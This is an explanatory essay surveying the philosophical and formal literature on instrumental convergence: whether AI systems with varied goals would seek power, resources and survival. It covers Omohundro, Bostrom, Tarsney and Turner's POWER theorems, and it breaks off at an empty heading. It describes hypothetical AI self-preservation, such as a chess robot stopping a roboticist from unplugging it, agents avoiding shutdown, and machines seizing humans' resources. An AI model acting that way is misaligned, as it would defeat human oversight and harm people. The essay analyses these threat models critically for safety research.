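# Whether power-seeking conclusions hold across the goals AI systems might plausibly have

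## The claim that most goals favour gaining power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, such as staying in operation, holding resources and having influence over others. Several philosophers and computer scientists have built on it to argue that highly capable AI systems would tend to gain power, possibly at humanity's expense, even if nobody gave them that goal. The argument's main appeal is that it requires no detailed knowledge of a particular system's goals, but critics also attack it for this.

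### Goals, utilities and rewards

A household robot might be sent to fetch a quart of milk. Having milk in the house is its *final goal*, something an agent values for its own sake. Keeping its battery charged and finding out which shops have milk are *instrumental goals*, which it pursues because they help it get the milk.

The robot now has a choice, with time for only one trip before the shops close. The corner shop is near but has milk on only 70% of evenings. The supermarket always has milk but is far away, so the milk comes late. The robot can also stay at home. A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents an agent's final goals. Suppose this robot's function assigns 1 to prompt milk, 0.6 to late milk and 0 to none. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The corner shop has an expected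 utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and the supermarket 0.6, so a robot that maximises expected utility goes to the corner shop. If late milk were worth 0.8 instead, the robot would go to the supermarket.

Suppose the robot can phone the corner shop first. It then goes there if the shop has milk and to the supermarket if not, which raises its expected utility from 0.7 to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. If late milk is worth 0.8 instead of 0.6, the call raises expected utility from 0.8 to 0.94. Two robots that would have gone to different shops both gain from the call, which is a very small example of instrumental convergence.

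A *reward function* looks much like a utility function on paper but is used differently. It scores states or actions, and developers use the scores to adjust the system during training. The goals the system learns need not match the scores. If the robot's makers reward it each time a customer confirms a delivery, it may end up with the goal of getting milk into the house, or of getting customers to press "confirm".

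### Omohundro's and Bostrom's statements

The thesis goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argued that even a chess-playing robot will act to prevent being switched off, because it would then play no more chess, which is very bad by its own standards. The robot will also seek space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of these helps with almost all goals.

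This claim assumes that capable systems maximise expected utility. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to approach this standard because other ways of choosing waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone eager to exploit them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also sceptical of such arguments, and adopts expected utility maximisation only as the standard account of pursuing one's goals rationally. The assumption allows any goal, so a robot can maximise expected utility whether its goal is to have milk or an empty fridge.

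Most later writers quote the wording in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom calls certain instrumental values convergent because attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. A companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a system's intelligence alone gives no reason to expect humane goals, and convergence becomes one of the few ways to predict what the system will do.

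Bostrom listed five convergent values. The milk robot has a modest version of each:

- self-preservation, since a robot wrecked on the way delivers nothing;
- goal-content integrity, or keeping one's present final goals, since a robot that someone reprograms to fetch bread will come back with bread;
- cognitive enhancement, which includes better information, such as the shop's answer on the telephone;
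- technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning what one has into what one wants, like a faster set of wheels;
- resource acquisition, for instance a spare battery or more money in the purse.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return serves most people's ends, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to file one. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the second entry on the list, goal preservation. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

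Power is not on the list and, as Tarsney notes, the concept has little explicit role in either Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's. Later writers used it as a heading for most of what the two had described. In this literature, power means roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, which Alexander Turner and colleagues later turned into a formal measure. A robot can bring about more outcomes if it survives, knows more and has more money.

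### What "most goals" can mean

Bostrom's "wide range" and Omohundro's "almost all" can't be established by counting goals, because there are too many to count. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow represents each possible set of desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world might turn out. Gallow then proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many of these functions favour each act, so counting gives neither act a majority. The claim therefore needs a *goal distribution*, which assigns probabilities to the goals an agent might have. "Most goals favour gaining power" then means that the goals favouring it carry more than half the probability. Gallow challenges anyone who objects to one distribution to say which other distribution gives the claim its meaning.

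The milk errand shows how much the result depends on the choice. Suppose that making the call lowers the robot's utility by 0.05, and that all households like prompt milk best and no milk least, with the value of late milk uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. About 76% of these goals then favour making the call. The exceptions are households for whom late milk is nearly worthless or nearly as good as prompt milk.

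The result changes if we no longer assume that anyone wants milk and instead treat all six rankings of the three outcomes as equally likely. A robot that ranks no milk highest stays at home, and one that ranks late milk highest goes straight to the supermarket. One that ranks prompt milk first and late milk last would not go to the supermarket, whatever the corner shop said. The call has value only to a robot that prefers prompt milk to late milk and late milk to none, so at most one goal in six favours paying for the call. If every robot instead prefers prompt milk to none and none to late milk, the share is zero.

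An example from the mathematical literature similarly shows that the size of an option's advantage can depend on how reward functions are weighted. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, includes a small environment with three routes. If every state has a reward of either 0 or 1, with equal chances, one route is optimal with probability 10/24, about 42%, and the other two with probability 7/24 each. If rewards can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the favoured route's share becomes (3 − γ)/6, where γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of reward for each further step of delay. This share is close to a half when γ is near 0 and falls to a third as γ approaches 1, which is no advantage among three routes. The same route leads under both weightings for any γ below 1.

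A defender can pick a weighting of goals and argue for it, but even a fairly careful choice can be less neutral than it looks. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, considers programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could work as utility functions. It defines a strategy as convergent if, on an intuitive assessment, the strategy follows from at least 90% of them. The range is meant to capture goals with compact descriptions. But each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so counting them equally, before excluding those that could not work as utility functions, puts nearly all the weight on the longest ones.

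The thesis that power-seeking is robust to an agent's goals can therefore mean three different things. The strongest version is that it holds for *every* goal. As a general rule this is false, and its supposed defenders don't claim it. Arbital explicitly limits the thesis to a default or a majority of cases. Gallow's counterexamples include an agent that wants only to die and has the chance to do so, and an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to develop advanced technology or hoard resources would delay the delivery. Something close to the universal claim can still be true of particular pairs of options. Tarsney calls a ranking of options "absolutely" convergent if an agent with randomly generated goals would choose the higher-ranked of any two with probability 1.

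A more modest claim is that the conclusion holds for most goals under any *even-handed* weighting. Tarsney requires such a weighting to be symmetric, so that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same utilities reshuffled among those outcomes. It must also rule out no region of possible goals in advance, and give probability zero to complete indifference. A ranking is "strictly" convergent if, under every weighting of this kind, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the higher-ranked of two options. This reading has the advantage that nobody has to defend one particular weighting. But the symmetry represents ignorance about an agent's goals. It treats a robot that wants an empty fridge as just as likely as one that wants milk, and any manufacturer knows more than that about its products.

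The remaining claim concerns the goals that *training is likely to produce*. It bears most directly on real systems, and symmetry cannot settle it, because the answer depends on what developers reward and what systems learn from those rewards. Realistic goals do not always make power less useful than random goals do. In the milk example, the share of goals that favour the call was at most a sixth across all six rankings. It rose to about three quarters for ordinary households and fell to zero for "at once or not at all".

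### From useful to catastrophic

A further gap opens between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that form a ladder, each stronger than the one below it:

1. *Goal Realization*: there are things, power supposedly among them, that would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
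2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In formulating the claim, Bostrom states Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Thorstad denies that the second follows from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law, and the money is not worth giving them up.

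Gallow rejects the same inference for a different reason, which doesn't involve scruples. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow's ends, but becoming one would take more time than the wealth is worth, and the attempt would probably fail. The same reason applies to the milk robot whenever the call's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Defenders of the claim accept this point. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who could pay $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco. That ticket would get the traveller there, but so would one for $400, so showing that a means beats doing nothing does not show that a rational agent would choose it.

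Even Goal Realization may need more support than it usually gets. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

The strongest version of the claim also depends on how much power agents would seek. Most people want a salary, far fewer would take a great deal of power at serious cost to others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad attributes this partly to the poor odds of success, but also to most people finding world domination unappealing in itself. An argument that AI agents would seek *some* power therefore doesn't show that they would seek more than an ordinary employee does.

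How far the bank robbery example applies to machines depends on what else a machine values. Thorstad holds back because of other concerns, whereas an agent that cared only about money would be deterred only by the robbery's risks and drawbacks. Bostrom's worrying cases are agents like this, such as a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. If it expected to calculate more of them by destroying humanity, nothing in its goal would count against doing so. The robbery example therefore leaves open whether AI agents would climb the ladder. But it shows that the usefulness of power can't settle the matter without some view of the agent's other goals, so the answer again depends on how possible goals are weighted.

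Defenders of the thesis say that the conclusion survives any reasonable weighting. According to Arbital, most imaginable designs lead to acquiring resources, so developers who want an exception would have to build it deliberately. The entry does not forecast whether they will try or succeed. Tarsney, who partly defends the thesis, argues that even a default could matter because, if most goals produce a tendency, it is at least hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed it.

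Critics reply that training produces exceptions. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that goals are random, but thinks it fair to suspect that a system trained for a task is more likely to want that task done than to have any of the many other possible desires. Thorstad argues that a system able to learn human values could come to prefer being shut down to disempowering humanity, and that this need not happen by chance. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) accept that training settles the question but still expect trouble. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, they concede that a robot fetching coffee needs to survive only until the coffee arrives, but they expect training to give more capable systems goals that span long periods and large scales.

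## Why resources and survival seem useful for any goal

Whether an agent wants milk, chess victories or the digits of pi, it needs energy to move anything and computation to work anything out. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, starts from the premise that most goals require physical and computational resources. This premise is the strongest ground for instrumental convergence because it depends more on the world agents act in than on their goals. It holds better for some resources than for others.

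### Energy, compute, survival and influence

Energy is the most widely useful resource, since every physical process needs some, and the same kilowatt-hour can turn a wheel, heat a furnace or run a processor. More energy helps an agent only if it has equipment that turns energy into what it wants and a shortage of energy is part of what holds it back. The milk robot gains nothing from a power station once its battery holds enough for the trip. Similarly, under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a rational system spreads its resources so that a little more would add the same expected utility in every use. The value of acquiring more depends on what the next unit would add, which for a modest errand can fall to zero long before the agent has much power.

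Computing power, or compute, lets an agent compare more plans, learn faster or run extra copies of itself. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, wants only to win as many games as possible. More compute would improve its search for moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. More resources keep helping the robot because there is always a stronger move to find or another game to win. But more thinking helps an agent only if it would change what the agent does. A robot that already knows the quickest way to the only open shop would take the same road after another hour of thinking.

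Survival preserves all of an agent's later choices at once. On Omohundro's account, if a roboticist is going to keep trying to unplug the chess robot, the robot has reason to stop the roboticist permanently, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. Omohundro also expects such systems to store their data redundantly and to make copies of themselves in different places. Strictly, an agent only needs *someone* to go on pursuing its goal, which could be a copy, so its own survival matters only if a successor would do worse. Omohundro thinks a copied system would still usually want to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment than of anyone else's. The argument also requires that the agent have something left to do, and a robot that cares only about the milk has nothing left to do once the milk has arrived.

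Influence can substitute for the other three. An agent that can persuade an electricity company to supply it needs no generator, and one whose owners trust it is less likely to be switched off. But influence is useful only when others control something the agent needs or could get in its way. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), describes a small experiment in which agents got in each other's way. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying unseen and the seekers for seeing them, but gave neither team any reward for handling the objects. The hiders learned to block the entrances, the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. The hiders had no direct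 use for the ramps but gained by keeping them from the seekers.

The two teams had opposite goals and competed for the same objects, roughly as the convergence thesis predicts. But the designers appear to have built the environment to see whether this kind of tool use would emerge, so the experiment provides little evidence about how common such situations are.

Carlsmith writes that power is extremely useful to accomplishing objectives, and that "it is so almost by definition". One way to understand this is to think of power as the number of options an agent has, since an agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to something it wants. Carlsmith also calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, which is compatible with the first remark because the definition doesn't determine which things give an agent power. Whether money, compute or influence does so depends on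 what the agent can exchange it for, and Carlsmith thinks that in the real world such resources serve a very wide variety of objectives.

### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney defines "more options" precisely enough to prove things about it. In decision theory, a *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The milk robot's trip to the corner shop is a lottery with a 70% chance of prompt milk and a 30% chance of none. Going to the supermarket, where late milk is certain, and staying home, where no milk is certain, are also lotteries. A *strategy* is a plan for every choice the agent might face, and each strategy produces one lottery over final outcomes. The set of lotteries open to an agent contains the results of all its strategies, including random ones such as tossing a coin to choose between the two shops. An agent with a larger set has more power, and Tarsney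 offers several ways of deciding when one set is larger than another.

The simplest way to compare power is *inclusion*. One situation gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Suppose the robot's telephone call is free. A robot that calls can still ignore the answer, so it keeps every lottery it had before. It also gains a new one, a 70% chance of prompt milk and a 30% chance of late milk, by going to the corner shop if the shop has milk and to the supermarket otherwise.

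Tarsney proves that, under any even-handed weighting of goals, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. The larger set contains every lottery in the smaller one, so it can't be worse, and an agent that finds the two equally good picks at random. Agents with some goals strictly prefer the larger set. Because agents can mix strategies, each set is a solid shape without dents. For any lottery that belongs only to the larger set, one can therefore draw a flat boundary with that lottery on one side and the whole smaller set on the other. This boundary corresponds to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utility functions do the same, so there is a more than zero probability that the agent strictly prefers the larger set. Adding half of the ties brings the total probability of choosing the larger set above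 50%.

Much of this result comes from ties between calling and not calling, though. If no robot is indifferent between two outcomes, the free call benefits one of the six possible rankings and makes no difference to the other five. With ties broken at random, a random robot calls with probability 1/6 + 1/2 × 5/6, or about 58%. If the call costs even a little, the robots with nothing to gain stop calling, so at most one in six still calls.

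*Interiority* is a stricter condition, under which the smaller set lies inside the larger without touching its edge. For example, a less reliable robot might achieve whichever of the three outcomes it aims for half the time, with each of the other two happening a quarter of the time. A better battery raises its success rate to 60% and lowers the probability of each other outcome to 20%. On a diagram, the lotteries available to the robot before the upgrade form a small triangle, surrounded by the larger triangle of lotteries available afterwards.

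Tarsney shows that in such cases a random agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. The lottery it likes best in the smaller set is strictly inside the larger set, so the agent can change that lottery's probabilities slightly in any direction and the result will still be available in the larger set. Unless it values all outcomes equally, it can therefore do better by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Agents that value all outcomes equally have probability zero under an even-handed weighting.

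Agents will therefore give something up for this kind of power. With the milk robot's original utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, the better battery raises expected utility from 0.65 to 0.72. If getting the battery means risking the outcome it likes least, the robot will accept any risk below about 9.7%. The limit is 6.25% for a robot that likes two of the outcomes equally well and about 16.7% for a robot that likes only one, and every other goal falls somewhere between. So whatever its goal, the robot will accept a 5% risk but not a 20% risk. Under mere inclusion, some agents would accept no risk at all.

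Survival fits this scheme. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. If it could produce the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, then survival is superior by inclusion, and usually by interiority as well. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised, because a living agent would have to imitate its own absence perfectly. It can't do that if people take precautions against it, if its idle hardware uses electricity that someone else needs, or if it values being gone by a certain time for its own sake.

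Information is also useful for many different goals, as the telephone call showed. Free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it, because the agent can always act as if it hadn't learned anything. This result is known as Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good. The same reasoning applies to improvements in thinking that let an agent learn more from evidence it already has.

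All-purpose resources such as money, energy and compute are the hardest to connect to interior superiority. They would give an agent interior superiority if they improved its chances of success at *anything* it might try, but Tarsney describes this connection as more tenuous. Interiority fails whenever the weaker position already lets the agent guarantee some outcome or rule one out. The original milk robot can guarantee an empty fridge by staying at home, so no resource could help a robot that wants the fridge empty.

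Neither proposition applies when an agent gains some lotteries but loses others, because neither set then contains the other. If the robot spends an extra hour charging, for example, it may be sure of reaching the supermarket but find the corner shop closed. Tarsney accepts that real options will rarely if ever stand in either relation, since most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. But idealized results can still be informative. Good's theorem is, although information is almost never free, and economists learn from infinitely repeated games that nobody plays. This defence seems right where the losses are small, because an interior gain outweighs a small enough loss. It is weaker where pursuing power closes off something the agent might value highly. The result then depends on the agent's goals, and Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power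 can avoid this dependence, although near-absolute power would attract most agents.

### Whether the thesis is trivial

Gallow suspects that some defences of the thesis make power useful by definition, as the ability to pursue your ends effectively and with no downside. But birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are also useful if they have no downside, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will seek those. Power of this kind also depends on what the agent wants, so someone who doesn't know the agent's ends can't tell what it would try to get, and has no reason to assume that humanity would lose if the agent gained power.

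If we instead define power as having more options, it is less clear that power is always useful. Gallow points out that choosing among more options takes more deliberation, and that having more options than other people can cause resentment. It isn't irrational to prefer a few options that someone else has selected.

Tarsney concedes that the two propositions are elementary but denies that they are therefore uninteresting. Unlike the definition that Gallow mocks, inclusion and interiority don't depend on the agent's ends, so an observer can apply them without knowing what the agent wants. Beyond calling power useful, the propositions imply that agents may give things up and take risks to get it, and they bring survival and information under one principle. An agent that minds deliberating would count a slow decision as a worse outcome than a quick one, so for that agent the longer menu doesn't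 contain everything the shorter one offered. The long-menu objection then becomes another case of a resource that the agent must give something up to get.

The reply works better for interiority than for inclusion. Someone with a free box of birthday candles can light them or leave them in a drawer, so the box enlarges the set of available lotteries. By the inclusion standard, candles are a form of power, and random agents tend to take them. If energy and compute differ from candles, it is because they improve an agent's chances at nearly everything it might attempt, which is what interiority is meant to capture. Whether they do is an empirical question that a definition can't settle. The triviality objection is therefore partly right about the weaker proposition. The stronger one avoids it, but applies to real resources only if Carlsmith's empirical claim is close to correct.

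Neither proposition implies that an agent would take anything from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend can bring about any order with certainty, and none of them loses by it. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. Studying that competition requires a model in which resources have locations where someone may already live.

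### A universe divided into regions

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had built a model of this kind some years earlier, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Its universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Resources can include technology as well as matter and energy. The resources the agent puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use resources up or produce new ones. At the end, the agent adds up the value it places on the final state of each region. It is *indifferent* to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

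An agent can still have reason to use the resources in such a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show this with what they call a *cheap lunch*, a plan within one region that yields new resources and eventually replaces any it uses. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later replace it. Suppose the agent has a best possible plan that leaves the region untouched, and a cheap lunch is available there using only resources that plan leaves idle. Adding the cheap lunch doesn't make the plan worse, so there is also a best possible plan that harvests the region. This shows only that the agent *may* harvest it. But if the new resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, the agent *must* act in the region to do as well as it can.

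The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference the region's condition could make to the agent's utility.

An agent that cares about only one region has no reason to protect the others. If the milk robot cares only about the kitchen, the rest of the universe matters to it only as a source of supplies. How much it takes depends on whether more supplies would improve the kitchen by its standards. A robot that wants as much milk there as possible will harvest every region that helps, but one that wants a single quart, and can get it with what it already has, gains nothing from the other regions. In the model, some of the second robot's best plans harvest those regions anyway and others don't, and its goal gives it no reason to prefer either kind.

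Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy "Bit Universe". Each region is a row of places, and each place holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110 and want it to stay that way, while another region reads 0000. An agent that cares only about the second region burns all four of the inhabitants' bits and uses the energy to produce 1111 there. If the agent also values 1s in the inhabited region, it burns bits there or sets them to 1 until at most one 0 is left. The inhabitants' pattern has two 0s, so they lose it in either case. To preserve it, the agent would have to care about the pattern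 itself.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only as long as trade brings in more resources than seizure would. Abundant resources elsewhere don't protect the inhabited region, because the agent can take both. These results contradict several writers' earlier predictions that powerful machines would prefer to trade with people, or would ignore them because there are ample resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that each square metre of land on Earth receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, with roughly ten times as much energy stored in plants and other living matter. Anyone who expects an indifferent superintelligence to leave the Earth alone has to argue that taking this energy would use up more resources than it provides, which they find implausible.

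That judgement doesn't follow from the theorems, which apply only where there is a "cheap lunch", meaning that an agent can gain more resources from a region than it spends acting there. People would defend a region they live in, and their resistance would reduce the agent's net gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow that trade may well be the easiest way to get resources from people unless the machine is much more powerful than all of humanity combined. Under the same model, a less powerful machine could have reason to cooperate.

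The model also depends on strong simplifications. Its agent always finds the best plan, as if it knew all of physics, and the regions affect one another only through the resources the agent carries between them. Tarsney objects that results from such specific environments can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that their agent stands outside the universe it acts on. They can represent its death only by adding a special rule that takes away its actions, so the model is much more informative about resources than about survival.

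## Theorems that count reward functions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had to build resources into their model to show that an agent would take them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) do without resources in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model contains only situations and the moves between them. They vary what the agent values and count how often its best plan keeps many situations within reach.

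### Candy, chocolate or a hug

The map is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems with rewards. It has a finite set of *states*, a set of *actions*, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

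A reward function R assigns a number R(s) to each state s, and the agent collects that number whenever it is in s. With a discount rate γ of 0.5, a reward at the next step counts half as much as one now, and a reward at the step after that counts a quarter as much. An *optimal* policy achieves the largest expected total of discounted reward. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, which Turner later considered a mistake for trained systems.

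Turner's introductory example has five states. From the start, the agent can take candy or go to a waiting room. From the waiting room, it can go to a chocolate bar or to a friend who gives hugs. Candy, chocolate and hug are final states, where the agent stays for good and collects the same reward at every step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

If γ is close to 0, only the next step counts, so the agent compares the candy with the waiting room itself. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so waiting is optimal for half of all reward functions. If γ is close to 1, almost all of the agent's reward comes from the state where it ends up. Each of the three final states has a one-in-three chance of being the best, and two of them lie beyond the waiting room, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of all reward functions.

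For γ between 0 and 1, the average reward over time from waiting is (1 − γ) times the waiting room's reward plus γ times the larger of the chocolate and hug rewards. The waiting room's reward averages 1/2, and the larger of the other two averages 2/3. Since the candy's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, its chance of falling below any number in that range equals that number. The probability that waiting is optimal is therefore (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or (3 + γ)/6, which is about 58% when γ is 0.5.

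This is the three-route environment from Turner's thesis, with candy as the favoured route. Candy beats each of the other two routes individually, but waiting keeps both of them open and so beats candy for every γ above 0.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define a state's POWER, in capitals, as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

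Here s is the state and γ is the discount rate. V\*(s, γ) is the *optimal value* of s, the largest expected total of discounted reward that any policy can achieve from s under the reward function R. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent gets it whatever it does. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution D. The discounted weights of all later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by that sum turns the total into an average reward per step, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards do.

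With uniform rewards, the best of n independent draws averages n/(n + 1). An agent at the candy has no choices left, so the candy's POWER is 1/2. The waiting room's POWER is 2/3 because the agent can still pick the better of two treats. At the start, POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4 as γ goes from near 0 to near 1, because a patient agent can effectively choose among all three final states.

An action *seeks more POWER* than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. This definition compares two actions at one point and doesn't classify whole policies as power-seeking or not. An agent that waits and then goes for the hug first seeks POWER and then gives it up, much as people earn money to spend it.

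POWER also depends on how patient the agent is, as measured by the discount factor γ. A state that offers two final states immediately has a POWER of 2/3. A state that offers three after a compulsory extra step has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4, which is higher only if γ is above 2/3.

POWER also depends on the goal distribution, D. If D puts all its weight on a single reward function that gives 1 for candy and 0 for everything else, the candy's POWER is 1 and the waiting room's is 0. The waiting room still offers more choices, but none that an agent with this goal wants. Anyone who uses POWER to predict behaviour therefore has to make some assumption about goals. Turner and colleagues approach this by reshuffling which states each goal rewards.

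### The permutation argument

An early version of the paper assumed that every state's reward came independently from the same distribution. The published theorems don't need this. They start from any reward function at all and consider its *permutations*, which hand out the same set of rewards to different states. Take the reward function that values only candy, and move its single 1 around the final states:

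| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move when γ is close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Take the candy |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Wait |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Wait |

Waiting is best in two of the three versions. (The 1 could also go to the start or the waiting room, but the agent passes through these only once, so they make no difference to its long-run average.)

The argument works for any other reward function. Suppose candy has the highest reward. Swapping its reward with the chocolate's gives a new function under which waiting is best. Different candy-favouring functions always give different waiting-favouring ones, because repeating the swap restores the original. So at least as many permutations favour waiting as favour candy. The reverse argument fails because a function that gives the hug the highest reward still favours waiting after the candy and chocolate rewards are swapped. Swapping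 candy's reward with the hug's instead gives a second set of functions that favour waiting, which explains the ratio of two to one.

To apply this to larger environments, Turner and colleagues define precisely what it means for one choice to offer everything another does and perhaps more. They describe each option by its *visit distribution*, which lists the discounted time the agent can expect to spend in each state if it follows a given policy. One set of options *contains a copy of* another if a single relabelling of the states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. Applying the relabelling twice must restore the original labels.

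Strictly, the options beyond the waiting room don't contain a copy of the candy option, because the agent can reach the candy one step sooner than the chocolate. If the agent had to pass through a corridor to reach the candy, they would contain a copy, because we could swap the corridor with the waiting room and the candy with the chocolate, and the timing would match. Without the corridor, the copy exists only if we compare just where the agent ends up and ignore how it gets there.

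The theorems therefore come in two groups. Those in the first hold for every discount rate but need the timing to match:

- If the options available from one state contain a copy of those available from another, then the first state has at least as much POWER under most permutations.
- If the options that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, the first action tends to lead to at least as much POWER. This requires that the agent can't get back to the choice after taking the second action.
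- Under the same copying condition, the first action also tends to be optimal at least as often. Here the requirement is that the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them.

The second group covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, the case where γ equals 1. These theorems compare long-run patterns, such as staying in one state forever or going round a loop. A state has at least as much POWER as another, under most permutations, if its long-run patterns contain a copy of the other's. If the larger of two sets of patterns contains a copy of the smaller, and neither set shares states with any pattern outside the two, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. Optimal policies therefore tend not to settle in any particular final state if they could settle somewhere else.

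Turner and colleagues intend their theorems to apply to shutdown. They take a small grid world from a standard AI textbook, with 11 states in which an agent could stay forever, and treat one of them as being switched off. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, each state has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best place to stay. A sufficiently patient agent therefore avoids shutdown under 10 out of 11 reward functions, even if doing so takes complicated steps. Adding more such states brings the share closer to 1.

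This figure depends on treating shutdown as a single state. Suppose a modeller includes a log of all the agent's past actions in each state, and lets the formal agent keep "acting" after shutdown, which changes only the log. Shutdown then leads to as many different states as any other action. If rewards are independent across all of them, avoiding shutdown brings no extra POWER. Probably nobody would train a robot to care about such a log, but excluding those rewards for that reason requires a judgement about which goals are realistic, and the permutation argument was supposed to avoid such judgements.

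### What "most" means in the theorems

Turner and colleagues call the set of all permutations of a reward function its *orbit*. A statement such as "waiting is optimal for most reward functions" means that, in every orbit, the reward functions that make waiting strictly better than the alternative are at least as numerous as those that make it strictly worse. Ties aren't counted. The published theorems apply the same test to goal distributions, which can be permuted in the same way. If a distribution treats every state alike, permuting it changes nothing, so the comparison holds for that distribution itself.

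This claim is strong in that it holds for any starting reward function, however harmless. If a family of goals includes every permutation of its members, those goals cannot all favour the smaller set of options, except where the alternatives are tied. For example, if a reward function makes switching off the best choice, some permutation of it makes staying on at least as good as switching off.

But "most" allows for exceptions within an orbit, such as the candy-lover, and it doesn't mean "most of the goals that an AI system is likely to have". Suppose that a manufacturer gives the milk robot a reward of 1 in every state with milk in the kitchen and 0 in every other state. A typical permutation assigns the same number of 1s to states without regard to milk. It might reward the robot for standing in the hall with a flat battery on Tuesday but not on Wednesday. The theorems give this goal as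 much weight as the original. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be likelier to specify some members of an orbit than others.

They suspected that the conclusion would hold anyway. In the early version they give examples of rewarding an agent every time it cleans a room, makes coffee or creates a vaccine for a deadly virus. They argue that seeking power seems optimal for all of these, because a deactivated agent can't collect any more reward. The examples are much more realistic than random permutations, but the argument depends heavily on the agent being rewarded every time. Such an agent always has another cup of coffee to make, so the examples are much weaker evidence about an agent whose goal is to make one cup.

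### When fewer choices are better

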